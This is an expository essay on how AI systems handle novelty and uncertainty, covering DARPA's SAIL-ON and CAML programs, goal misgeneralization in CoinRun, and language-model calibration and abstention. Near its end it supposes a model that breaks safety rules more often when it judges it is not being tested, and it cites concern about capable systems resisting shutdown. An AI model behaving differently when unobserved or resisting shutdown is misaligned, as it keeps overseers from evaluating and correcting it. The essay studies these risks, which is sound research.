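NATO's 1999 air campaign against Serbia shows why armed forces might want this. In *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023) recount that Serbian troops were better equipped and more steadfast than expected. Serbian air defenses forced allied aircraft to fly higher than planned, which made targets harder to find, and the Serbs unexpectedly limited the radar emissions of their missile systems. Allied forces had to solve these problems during the campaign. Most of Chadwick's team worked at a Navy research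 center in San Diego, and they later helped bring SAIL-ON's methods into military simulations.

### Eight kinds of novelty

Nobody can test a system against everything unexpected, so the program needed a list of the kinds of things that could change. The Defense Sciences Office put a draft in its call and invited applicants to correct it. A working group of researchers from the program then revised the list several times. Holder and colleagues illustrate the final version with chess:

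| Type | What is new | Example in chess |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things that have no goals | The board has more columns |
| Agents | Things that have goals | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| Actions | How another agent behaves | The opponent takes more time per move |
| Relations | A fixed relationship between things | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
| Interactions | How things affect one another | Capturing a piece also costs the player a piece |
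| Environment | Something independent of particular things | All pieces move forward one square every three turns |
| Goals | What another agent is trying to achieve | A player must capture one piece of each type to win |
| Events | Changes that no agent directly causes | Captured pieces return after a delay |

The program started with novel objects, added the next four types of novelty in its second phase, and added the last three in its third. By the end, every AI system had to handle all eight types in three domains, such as games or image recognition, and in a military simulation.

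The table makes the categories look more distinct than they are. The sixth was "rules" in Chadwick and colleagues' version, and they noted that some novelties fit more than one type and that the later types are more complex but not necessarily harder to handle. Doctor, Task and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains*, use "complexity" for the range of possibilities in a domain and "difficulty" for the challenge that a specific novelty poses. For example, a chess program could ignore an opponent who thinks for longer, but a board with extra columns might stop it from playing at all.

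Some novelties make no practical difference. If a system models missiles as flying at most 50 km and one flies 51 km, the model is wrong, but the error may never affect a mission. The program's researchers called this a nuisance novelty and concentrated on changes that mattered, which they graded as easy, medium or hard.

Chadwick and colleagues began with fixed values for each grade but proposed to draw them from bell curves later. For a missile's range, the curves had averages of 50, 55 and 60 km and standard deviations of 2, 2.5 and 3 km. These curves overlap, so a range drawn from the hard curve would be shorter than one drawn from the medium curve about one time in ten.

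### Hiding the novelty from the designers

A test of how a system handles surprises is much less informative if the system's designers know the surprise in advance. The Defense Sciences Office complained that researchers had been inventing the novelties used to test their own solutions. The speech-recognition test that Amodei and colleagues proposed in 2016 had the same weakness.

In SAIL-ON, six teams built the test domains and the software that generated novelties, and ten other teams built the AI systems, which the program called agents. A firewall kept the agent teams from learning about the novelties. The plan also assigned a government team to check the results and run the military test.

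Each agent had to work in several domains, which made it harder to tune an agent to one game. The domains included Angry Birds, Minecraft, Monopoly, the shooting game ViZDoom, and CartPole, in which a player balances a pole on a moving cart. Other teams worked on recognizing images and human activities. *Generating novelty in open-world multi-agent strategic board games* describes the Monopoly platform, which keeps the simulator separate from agent development. The platform's novelties include adding dice and shuffling the spaces on the board.

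Holder and colleagues concede that secrecy makes results hard for peer reviewers to verify, but they consider it essential for building agents that can handle an open world.

### Detecting a hidden change

A SAIL-ON trial is a long series of games or images. It starts with normal ones, and at some point the evaluators introduce a novelty without telling the agent. The agent has to keep doing its task and report any suspected change. The baseline, a state-of-the-art system with no special means of handling novelty, goes through the same series. The evaluators repeat the trial many times, introducing the novelty at different points.

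A trial counts as correctly detected if the agent raises its first alarm after the change. The program used three measures of detection:

- CDT, the share of trials that the agent correctly detects.
- FP, the share of trials in which it raises at least one false alarm before the change.
- FN-CDT, the average number of novel games or images that pass before the alarm, counting only correctly detected trials.

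Suppose an agent raises an alarm before the change in 10 of 100 trials, after it in 75, and never in 15. Its CDT is 75% and its FP is 10%. If the 75 correct alarms come after four novel games on average, its FN-CDT is 4. FN-CDT ignores the 15 missed trials, so an agent that detects only obvious changes can appear fast.

The CDT measure heavily penalizes agents that raise occasional false alarms. An agent with a 1% chance of a false alarm in each normal game would fail about 40% of trials that start with 50 normal games, before the novelty appears. A deployed system could run for much longer than that without encountering a novelty.

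### Measuring the recovery

Two further measures describe how well an agent does its task after the change. The first is novelty reaction performance:

NRP = agent's score after the novelty / baseline's score before the novelty

The second is performance task improvement:

PTI = agent's score after the novelty / (agent's score after + baseline's score after)

Suppose the baseline wins 80% of its games before the novelty and 30% after it, while the agent wins 60% after it. The agent's NRP is 60/80, or 0.75, because it wins three-quarters as often as the baseline did before the novelty. Its PTI is 60/(60 + 30), or 0.67, which is its share of the two post-novelty win rates combined. A PTI of 0.5 would mean that the agent and the baseline did equally well after the novelty.

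The program calculated both measures over all the games after the novelty. It also calculated both over the first 10% of those games, to show how quickly the agent reacts, and PTI over the last 10%, to show how well the agent eventually performs.

Either measure can mislead on its own. If a novelty makes the game easier and both the agent and the baseline rise from 80% to 90%, the agent's NRP is 1.13 although it has not adapted to anything. Its PTI is only 0.5, because it did no better than the baseline. If the baseline scores zero after a novelty, the agent's PTI is 1 even if it wins only one game in a hundred, but its NRP is low.

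### Scenario Zero

Chadwick and colleagues applied the program's ideas to a simulated mission called Scenario Zero. An AI agent controls a fighter jet that must destroy an enemy ammunition store while avoiding two nearby missile launchers. The agent succeeds as long as the missiles keep their usual range.

Then the range increases. The agent plans a route that would have been safe before, and the enemy shoots down the jet. The agent does not detect the change, so it sends more aircraft, and the enemy destroys those too.

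Replanning does not help, because every new plan uses the same wrong range. This is the gap between model and world that Smith described in 1985. The lost aircraft are evidence that the model is wrong, but the agent has no way to use that evidence.

Other novelties in the scenario are less predictable than a better missile. A launcher might start to move, or turn out to be a decoy. A sensor might fail and send no data or false data. The launchers might stop guarding the ammunition store and hunt the jet. A civilian town might lie near the target, so that the jet is not allowed to fire there.

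The agent scores 1 if it destroys the target on time without losing an aircraft, 0.5 if it gives up the mission without losses, and 0 if it loses an aircraft or runs out of time. Giving up therefore works like the reject option in Chow's 1957 rule. If an attack can only succeed or fail, an agent that maximizes its average score should attack whenever its chance of success is above 50%, which is a low threshold for risking an aircraft.

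Chadwick and colleagues also took a score of 0.5 or 1 as a sign that the agent had detected the novelty, but an agent can win by luck or give up for the wrong reason. The Navy's later tests and SAIL-ON's other results show that success and detection don't always occur together.

### An agent that repairs its model

Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World*, tested a possible solution in a realistic military simulator. They used HYDRA, a planning program that had already handled novelties in Angry Birds and CartPole. HYDRA has an explicit model of its world, which includes numbers such as the range of an enemy missile. It works as follows:

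1. Find a plan that succeeds according to the model.
2. Carry out the plan and compare the result with the model's prediction.
3. If the difference exceeds a threshold, treat it as evidence of a novelty.
4. Try changes to the numbers in the model until its prediction matches the result.
5. Use the repaired model to plan the next mission.

In the test, an F-35 had to attack a radar station about 90 km from an enemy missile site. HYDRA's model divided the area into cells about 25 km wide and gave the missiles a range of two cells. The researchers ran a campaign of 20 battles and increased the missiles' range from 40 to 90 km in the second battle. After the enemy shot down an aircraft, HYDRA changed the range in its model from two cells to four. It then found a route around the danger that took 41 steps instead of 33.

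The baseline agent won 15 of the 19 battles after the change, or 79%, because the missiles did not always hit. HYDRA won 18, or 95%. Both had won every battle before the change, so HYDRA's NRP was 0.95. Its PTI was only 0.55, because the baseline had also done well.

This is weak evidence that HYDRA was better. The two agents lost five battles between them, and assigning those losses at random would give the baseline at least four of them about 17% of the time. Chao and colleagues also report in one place that the baseline's mission failed completely 21% of the time, which matches the four losses, but in another place they give 37%.

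The test also involved less surprise than SAIL-ON's design called for. The researchers had chosen the missile's range as the number HYDRA could repair because it was among the most important in the mission. The result therefore shows that a planner can correct a number its designers expected to change, but not that it could have discovered a kind of change they had not considered.

### More novelties, and some wrong explanations

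In a 2024 paper with the same title, Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues tested six of the eight types of novelty. They introduced each at a random point in a campaign of 20 battles and varied its strength. HYDRA could now repair five parts of its model: areas of severe weather, no-fly zones, protected sites near a target, the range of each enemy's missiles, and how much damage an enemy could survive.

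The high-fidelity simulator gave these results after three of the novelties:

| Novelty | Targets destroyed, baseline | Targets destroyed, HYDRA | Aircraft surviving, baseline | Aircraft surviving, HYDRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer missile range | 0% | 9% | 0% | 64% |
| Tougher target | 0% | 64% | 100% | 93% |
| Severe weather | 0% | 71% | 100% | 100% |

When the missiles' range increased, HYDRA learned to save most of its aircraft but seldom completed the mission. Measured by targets destroyed, its NRP was only 0.09, while its PTI was a perfect 1 because the baseline destroyed none. The baseline's result also differs greatly from the 79% success rate of 2023, though the setups were not the same. The contrast shows that HYDRA's advantage depends heavily on how badly a novelty affects the baseline.

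In a fourth test, a protected site stood close to the target. The right response was to call off the attack, and HYDRA reduced the share of battles that destroyed the protected site from 100% to 5%. A simulated news report after the battle revealed the damage, so HYDRA did not have to detect this novelty by itself.

HYDRA sometimes did worse than the baseline before any novelty appeared. The baseline destroyed every target, while HYDRA destroyed 78% in the missile-range campaign and 83% in the campaign with the tougher target. Its false-positive rates in these campaigns were 22% and 17%, the same as the shares of targets it failed to destroy. This suggests that false alarms made HYDRA repair a model that was already good enough. Chao and colleagues explain that the model did not yet account for all the simulator's normal randomness.

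Doctor and colleagues describe the same danger for an underwater robot whose developers had tested it in a simple simulation. In the simulation, sensor readings changed only when something had really changed. In the sea, noise also changes the readings, so the robot might keep detecting differences and making new plans until it drifted off course and lost contact with its operators. Its developers solved the problem by grouping similar readings, so small differences no longer triggered a new plan.

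HYDRA also found wrong explanations that happened to work. In a simpler simulator, Chao and colleagues introduced an advanced enemy fighter in one campaign and changed where enemy aircraft patrolled in another. In both cases HYDRA lost aircraft and often inferred that the missiles' range had increased. It planned routes farther from the missile site, which by chance also avoided the enemy aircraft. It then destroyed all the targets, although only half of its own aircraft survived.

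A wrong explanation of this kind works only while the two dangers are close together. If the fighters moved away from the missile site, HYDRA would avoid the wrong place. Like the climbing robot on the icy slope, HYDRA can choose only among explanations its designers allowed, although it at least detects that something is wrong.

### Comparing agents with people

*NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) shows how far agents were from human performance. Its tests are based on Angry Birds, a game in which the player fires birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. They combine eight novelties, one of each SAIL-ON type, with five kinds of physical task, such as making an object roll into a pig or fall on it. In all 40 combinations, the player had to deal with the novelty to solve the task.

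The researchers recruited 47 volunteers who were not experienced players. Each volunteer did ten trials, each with one to four normal tasks followed by four novel ones. The researchers also tested 11 computer agents, which did 40 trials for each combination, with 40 novel tasks per trial.

People correctly detected the novelty in 96% of trials, usually in the first novel task. Datalab, the best of the four agents that had to detect novelties, did so in about 45%. These agents looked for a change in how often they succeeded, so they could not detect a novelty by sight alone. Pig Shooter, which always aimed directly at a pig, had the shortest average delay of the four but correctly detected the novelty in only about 15% of trials. An agent that fired at random did so in about 28%, so a modest score may be little evidence of an ability to detect novelty.

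The two most successful agents, DQN Adapt and Relational Adapt, used neural networks trained by reinforcement learning and an extra component for adapting to novelty. This table gives the share of tasks solved late in each trial:

| Novelty | Change in the game | People | DQN Adapt | Relational Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Pig or block of a new color | 95% | 79% | 80% |
| Agents | Fan that blows objects sideways | 85% | 73% | 67% |
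| Actions | Stronger upward air current | 78% | 56% | 63% |
| Interactions | Round wooden objects become magnetic | 69% | 75% | 72% |
| Relations | Slingshot on the other side | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| Environment | Gravity pulls upward | 92% | 1% | 0% |
| Goals | Air current pushes down instead of up | 78% | 45% | 54% |
| Events | Storm after the first bird | 76% | 21% | 20% |

The agents had two advantages over people in this comparison. The researchers told them when the novelty started and gave them more novel tasks. The table shows the agents' results on the last 20 of 40 novel tasks, and people's results on the last two of four. The agents did better than people with the magnetic objects, but not within their first four novel tasks.

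People had an advantage too, because they already knew about wind and magnets from everyday life. Only their appearance in the game was new to people, while an agent might have to learn their effects from scratch.

The agents failed almost completely when the slingshot moved or gravity changed direction, because they aimed with a trajectory calculator that Gamage and colleagues had supplied for the normal game. The agents could learn to choose different shots but not to correct the calculator. Human players aimed the other way. As with HYDRA's missile range, an agent's ability to adapt depended on whether its designers had made the relevant part adjustable.

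Ordinary learning was too slow to solve the problem, because forty tasks give this type of neural network very little experience, though they would be a lot for a person. A DQN agent that kept retraining during the trial solved 21% of the late tasks with the fan, compared with 6% for one that had stopped learning and 73% for DQN Adapt.

### Reacting without detecting

Holder and colleagues draw their lessons from three major evaluations but do not report the results in full. They have a stake in the program, since Ted Senator managed it for DARPA, and Lawrence Holder and Bryan Loyall led teams in it. Some of their lessons still count against ideas the program was built on.

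The most important finding is that a good reaction to novelty did not directly depend on accurate detection. Some agents kept performing well because their methods never relied on the details that had changed. For example, a player who chooses each move by looking at the current board may not need to adjust when two pieces swap starting positions. Detection also uses time and computing power that an agent could spend on its task.

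In *NovPhy*, human volunteers had to change their aim only slightly when the upward air current became stronger in the simplest type of task. Their success did not depend on whether they had noticed the novelty. But in some other combinations of novelty and task, people who took longer to notice the change performed somewhat worse.

Identifying the type of novelty didn't significantly improve adaptation either, even though the program had devoted much effort to its eight types. An agent can find a response that works without the correct explanation, because several explanations may lead to the same response, as HYDRA's mistakes about the enemy fighters illustrate.

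Detecting novelty can still be valuable to people when it does not improve the agent's performance. A commander whose aircraft has survived a new type of missile needs to know about the missile before sending another aircraft. An agent that handles novelty without reporting it also gives no warning that it may be close to its limits.

Image recognition and games also needed different methods. An agent in a game can try something and see what happens, whereas an image classifier gets feedback only if somebody provides the correct label. Success in Minecraft is therefore limited evidence that a system could handle unfamiliar radar images.

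Finally, the researchers found no clear way to measure in advance how difficult a novelty would be. The difficulty depends heavily on the agent. The moved slingshot, for example, was trivial for people to handle but impossible for the programs. The Defense Sciences Office had explicitly aimed for a theory of novelty with quantitative measures of difficulty. Without such measures, a system's success on one set of hidden novelties is weak evidence of how it will handle the next set.

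### Forecasting competence before a mission

In Chao and colleagues' 2023 test, the baseline still succeeded in 79% of battles after the missiles' range increased. The researchers noted that this success rate could make it difficult for a person to decide whether to fly the mission. The baseline could not provide the figure itself, so a commander would have had to learn it by losing aircraft. SAIL-ON was not meant to solve this problem.

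In its Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) program, DARPA wanted machines to express both their competence and their strategy in terms that people understand. A useful competency statement gives the task, the conditions, the expected result and the strategy. For a strike mission, it might give a 95% chance of success by a northern route in clear weather, but only 60% in a storm.

A system can produce such a statement by rehearsing the mission in a simulator. Suppose it simulates 1,000 flights in clear weather and succeeds in 950. It would then estimate a 95% chance of success in clear weather, with a random error of about 1.4 percentage points in either direction. It could repeat the rehearsal in other kinds of weather to get a separate estimate for each. The same calculation works for any task that a system can simulate.

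Evaluators need real missions or an independent simulator to test whether such statements are calibrated. They would have to check each set of conditions separately, because overconfidence in storms could cancel out excessive caution in clear weather and make the average look right.

Rehearsing in a simulator cannot reveal the simulator's own errors. If simulated missiles fly 40 km and real ones fly 90 km, all 1,000 rehearsals use the wrong range. Running a million would make the estimate more precise but no more correct. The system would need evidence from outside the simulator, such as an unexpected radar signal or a lost aircraft, to detect that its forecast no longer applied. A competency statement therefore depends on detecting novelty, even in cases where the system could react well without detecting it.

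### From self-assessment to guarantees

In 2024 DARPA announced AI Quantified, a program that seeks mathematical guarantees about what AI systems can do. Its manager, Patrick Shafto, had led a team at Rutgers University in SAIL-ON. SAIL-ON and CAML both left open the question of how to predict where a system will succeed without testing it in every situation. AI Quantified takes up that question, though it is not a direct continuation of either program.

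SAIL-ON measured performance after a surprise, and a competency statement forecasts performance under stated conditions. A guarantee would have to cover a whole class of problems, including untested ones, and define that class precisely enough for a user to tell whether a new situation belongs to it. For the F-35 mission, a proof that covered missiles with ranges up to 60 km would be useful only if the commander had good reason to believe that the enemy's missiles could not reach farther.

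## Civilian research since 2019 on goals, language models and uncertainty

SAIL-ON took an agent's own goal as given, and its "goals" category covered only the goals of other agents. In the same years, civilian safety researchers studied whether training could give an agent the wrong goal without anyone noticing. They also turned from image classifiers to language models. People ask these models about almost anything, and often nothing about a question shows whether the model can answer it.

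### Shifts taken from practice

Many robustness tests use artificially damaged photographs. ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich released in 2019, adds effects such as blur, noise and fog to ImageNet photographs. Researchers can control this damage precisely, but they do not choose how a hospital's images change when it buys a new scanner.

*WILDS* (2020) is a collection of data sets whose shifts come from real applications. *Wild-Time* (2022), a benchmark of changes over time, describes *WILDS* as ten data sets on tasks such as recognizing medical images, classifying land use from satellite pictures and completing computer code.

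The damage a shift does is hard to measure because the new cases may also be harder. Suppose a model is right about 90% of scans from familiar hospitals and 70% of scans from a new one. If a model trained on the new hospital's own scans reaches only 75%, the shift accounts for 5 points of the drop and the harder cases for the other 15. WILDS aimed for a fair comparison for each data set but, because of practical limits, chose it case by case.

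WILDS includes only data sets in which the shift caused a large drop in performance, and discusses separately some real shifts that did little harm. It is therefore good evidence that natural shifts can cause serious failures, but it can't show how often they do.

Better models still have this problem. Hekler and colleagues found that corrections to a network's calibration can still make it worse on badly corrupted photographs. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists distribution shift among the causes of errors in language models. Its example is whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, a question that may be rare in training data and that some models may get wrong.

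A model can also fail on an unusual question for reasons other than unfamiliarity. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered two or three. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons in writing before it answers, spelled out the word and counted one. The two models probably had similar training data, so the older model's weakness may explain the error better than the question's unfamiliarity.

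### The coin at the end of the level

A trained agent can also fail in a new situation by keeping its skills but using them for a goal its designers did not intend. This is called goal misgeneralization. Langosco, Koch and colleagues first demonstrated it experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

Their main experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and there is no other way to score. The researchers trained the agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 automatically generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place that the agent could reach.

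In the test levels, the agent generally ignored the coin and went on to the end, though it could still handle the enemies and obstacles. The reward was specified correctly, since the agent received it only for getting the coin. But in every training level, an agent that always moved right earned the same reward as one that looked for the coin, and moving right appears to have been easier to learn.

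Even an agent that could not see the coin would sometimes hit it by accident. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often this would happen and used the result as a baseline. The trained agent missed the coin less often than such an agent would, so it wasn't completely indifferent to the coin.

They also made the wall passable to check whether the agent was heading for it or simply moving right. The agent went through all 114 times it reached the wall.

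In another test, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The researchers then gave it mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designers cared about color or shape, which they never had to decide during training.

### Why a warning system can miss it

A novelty detector might not give a warning in CoinRun, because the test levels contain the same coins, enemies and walls as the training levels, and only the coin's position is new. A detector that had learned where coins usually appear could flag the change, but one that looked for unfamiliar objects would find none. MIRI's example of a Soviet tank under a cloudy sky presents the same problem.

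A competence report could be just as misleading. If the agent based its forecast on rehearsals in its training simulator, the forecast would be accurate only for levels with the coin at the end. If the report covered the agent's ability to survive and reach the end of a level, it could be accurate for the test levels too, but it wouldn't show whether the agent would get the coin.

Langosco and colleagues trained their agent with two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that predicts how much reward will follow. They examined the critic's predictions for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The predictions were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. If the agent had reported these predictions, it would have forecast high reward at the end wall even with no coin there.

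The formal definition of goal misgeneralization shows what a warning system would need. It compares two explanations of an agent's path, one that the agent is pursuing some goal and the other that it is reacting mechanically to whatever is in front of it. The agent has misgeneralized its goal if the goal-seeking explanation fits better but the agent earns little reward.

Langosco and colleagues applied the definition to paths in a small grid world. A path to the right square and a path to the wrong square each had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while a path from a policy that had lost its skill had a probability of 0.07. Behavior alone could therefore show whether an agent was skilled, but determining whether it had the right goal required information about the reward.

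An agent that still receives its reward could detect a drop in it, as some agents in *NovPhy* did by tracking their success rate. Many systems have no such score once they are in use. A game counts coins automatically, for example, but a person has to check whether a household robot has done what its owner wanted.

More varied training helps. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went after the coin much more reliably in the test. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level. The agent found coins anywhere in the test levels, including places where no training coin had been.

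These remedies take little effort and are effective, but they depend on knowing what to vary. The researchers knew that the coin's position mattered because they had designed the problem. Outlier exposure is similarly limited because someone has to collect the outliers. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained only with the coin at the end behaved correctly when it kept learning in the test levels, without any information about reward. It still needed experience of the changed levels, which a system facing a sudden change would not have.

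Civilian researchers also studied goal misgeneralization, which neither SAIL-ON nor CAML had set out to study. Langosco and colleagues traced public discussion of related concerns back to 2016, and worried most about very capable systems that might pursue a wrong goal and resist being shut down. They acknowledged AI Safety Camp, Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund and the German Research Foundation, but no military funder.

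### Confidence before and after an answer

Language models raised a new form of the question of self-assessed competence, because they answer fluently whether or not they know the answer. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) asked whether three strong models of the time, T5, BART and GPT-2, were well calibrated, and found that the answer was "a relatively emphatic no".

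Two years later Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, separated two estimates that a model can make:

- P(True) is the probability the model gives that a particular answer, which it has already produced, is correct.
- P(IK), for "I know", is the probability the model gives that it knows the answer to a question.

P(IK) is the closer of the two to a competence statement, because it doesn't depend on a particular answer and the model can give it before answering. Its correct value can also be measured. If a model answers the same question 20 times, with some randomness each time, and is right 14 times, the correct P(IK) is 70%.

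Training can distort a model's confidence. Language models first learn to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and are then trained further to be more useful. Kalai and colleagues reprint an OpenAI chart showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

Some of this distortion is easy to correct. Moon (2026) notes in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that Kadavath and colleagues' further-trained models looked miscalibrated until the researchers adjusted one number, the temperature. The scores are divided by the temperature before SoftMax turns them into probabilities. If two options score 10 and 8, a temperature of 2 turns the scores into 5 and 4, which lowers the model's confidence from 88% to 73% without changing its answer.

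### Why pretraining leads to invented facts

Even a perfectly calibrated text predictor can produce falsehoods. Suppose a model has learned that obituaries give a date of birth, and it writes an obituary for a person who was not in its training data. If it follows the usual form, it has to give a date, and with 365 equally likely dates it will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a model will be in this position from the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. They build on Alan Turing's method for estimating the chance of meeting something new. If a naturalist has caught 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in the catch, the next butterfly has roughly a 20% chance of belonging to a new species. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in a model's training data appear only once, about 20% of further birthdays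 will probably belong to people who don't appear in that data.

For facts that follow no pattern, they prove that with a probability of at least 99%

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples that state a fact found only once, w is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. For birthdays, w is 364. If s is 20% and N is 100 million, the bound is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or 18%, minus δ. If N were only 10,000, the third term alone would be 90%, and the bound would be negative and therefore uninformative.

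The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model and its training text. It allows for a model that always says "I don't know", which makes no errors but has a δ close to 1 because people rarely say this in the training text. The result therefore does not imply that errors are inevitable in a finished product, because later training can make a model less like its training text and more willing to admit ignorance.

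This proof uses "calibration" in an unusual sense, to mean that the model assigns the right amount of probability to text it scores as likely.

Out-of-distribution inputs do not explain most of the facts that language models invent. A question about an obscure person's birthday has the same form as one about Einstein's, so a detector of unusual wording would find little difference between them. The model needs to estimate whether it can answer correctly.

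### Chow's rule as an exam instruction

Later training should teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing never lowers the expected score. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine scored answers this way and the tenth gave partial credit for abstaining.

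*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work published in *Nature*, gives an example of the effect. On the SimpleQA set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly and would rank higher on a leaderboard based on accuracy.

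Their remedy is to state a penalty in the question itself. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so a model with confidence p expects

p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9

points from answering. This is positive only when p is above 0.9.

This is Chow's rule. Subtracting each of Kalai and colleagues' scores from 1 gives exactly the costs in the character-reading example. Their 2026 version rewards abstention instead of penalizing mistakes, but it leads to the same decision:

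| Scoring | Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Conversion to Chow's costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's costs | 0 | 1 | 10 | None |
| Penalty for mistakes (2025) | +1 | 0 | −9 | 1 − score |
| Reward for abstaining (2026) | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 × (1 − score) |

In each row, the best policy is to answer when the probability of being right is above 90%. This rule appeared in a 1957 paper by Chow, so it was almost 70 years old. Moon cites Chow's 1970 paper for it.

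Kalai and colleagues suggested stating the rule openly and using it in the benchmarks that developers already care about. They acknowledged that an ideal penalty would reflect the practical harm of a mistake, which differs between users. Stating the threshold avoids a dispute over the right value, because a model that can estimate its own confidence can follow any threshold. If the threshold is hidden, a model that answers less often and one that answers more often may each do best under a different penalty.

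Chow's machine always applied the rule because its engineers had programmed the threshold into it. A language model instead has to read the rule, estimate its own confidence and compare that estimate with the threshold.

### Whether models follow the rule

Kalai and colleagues tried stated thresholds on four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5), using the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. According to Moon, all four abstained more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they scored lower than they would have by never answering.

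A model can score lower than it would by always abstaining, even if most of its answers are correct. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns nothing. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 42 right earns 42 points for those and 30 for abstaining on the other 40. Its total of 72 is below the 75 it would have earned by abstaining on everything. It was right on 70% of the questions it answered, and it needed 75% to match that score.

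Moon studied smaller models in more detail. His main test put 1,000 short factual questions to 12 versions of four openly available models, which had between 3 and 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, always abstaining would have earned 75 points out of 100. All 12 versions did worse, earning between 48 and 69.

On 500 of the questions, Moon told the models to reply with only an answer or the words "I abstain". At the 75% threshold, this instruction raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But when he kept the instruction and raised the threshold from 50% to 90%, abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points, so the models were responding to the option of saying "I abstain" and hardly at all to the stakes.

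Without the extra line, raising the confidence threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 5.5 points. Some decisions were also inconsistent. A model that declines a question at a 75% threshold should also decline it at 90%, unless its confidence estimate has changed. In one version, the decisions on up to 40% of the questions did not fit any fixed set of estimates.

To test whether these models failed only because they could not estimate their own confidence, Moon supplied the estimate. He showed a model its own earlier answer, told it the probability that the answer was correct, and stated the threshold. A model told 80% should give the answer if the threshold is 50% and withhold it if the threshold is 90%. The average score was 0.037, on a scale where 1 means following this rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, so poor confidence estimates were not the only problem.

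Putting the threshold outside the model, as Chow's engineers would have done, made its decisions consistent. Software compared a corrected version of P(True) with the threshold and blocked the answer if the corrected value fell below it. When Moon fitted the correction to the questions used in the test, the method did clearly better at the 50% threshold than the line offering "I abstain". When he fitted it to one collection of questions and applied it to another, the distributional shift made the confidence estimate less reliable, and the method did worse than that line at the 75% threshold.

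Moon worked alone, and his results for small models may not apply to the largest ones. The four leading models at least abstained more when the threshold rose. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that confidence strongly predicted when GPT-4o would abstain, with an effect about ten times as large as that of other factors, such as question difficulty. But in another test that Moon cites, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. A model can use its confidence to decide whether to answer without using the threshold its user has set.

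### Calibration and training in 2026

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 language models to state their confidence in answers to 200 private multiple-choice questions. It graded them with the Brier score, which is the average of

(stated confidence − result)²

where the result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better.

A model that is right 70% of the time but assigns 100% confidence to every answer has a Brier score of 0.3. On questions with four options, random guessing with 25% confidence scores 0.19, which is better. This explains how several of the 15 models could do worse than random guessing with accurate confidence, despite their reasonable accuracy.

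The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Larger models and more reasoning generally helped, but newer models were not always better. Two models scored better than the human tester, though one person is a weak benchmark. The random guesser is perfectly calibrated but its answers are useless, so good calibration is not enough.

Developers can train models to abstain more often. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded models for answering "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The size of the reward controlled how cautious the model became.

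Training one model to adjust its caution to each request is harder. Moon trained a model on examples with two thresholds, and the model did not respond consistently to thresholds it had not seen in training. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but it still failed the test he had set in advance, mainly because its decisions often departed from the rule he had trained it on. A developer may therefore be able to build one model for trivia and a more cautious one for medicine, but it remains difficult to build a single model that switches reliably between the two levels of caution.

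### When a model can recognize a test

A stated scoring rule also shows the model that somebody is grading its answer. Kalai and colleagues see this as an advantage of their method, because people guess more in exams than in everyday life and a model could learn to do the same. But a model that abstains when given a scoring rule may still guess when an ordinary user asks the same question without one.

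Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. It matters when the model behaves differently in the two. Suppose a model breaks a safety rule in 1% of the situations it takes for tests and 10% of those it takes for real, and that it identifies both correctly 90% of the time. Then

- rate in tests = 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%
- rate in real use = 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.1%

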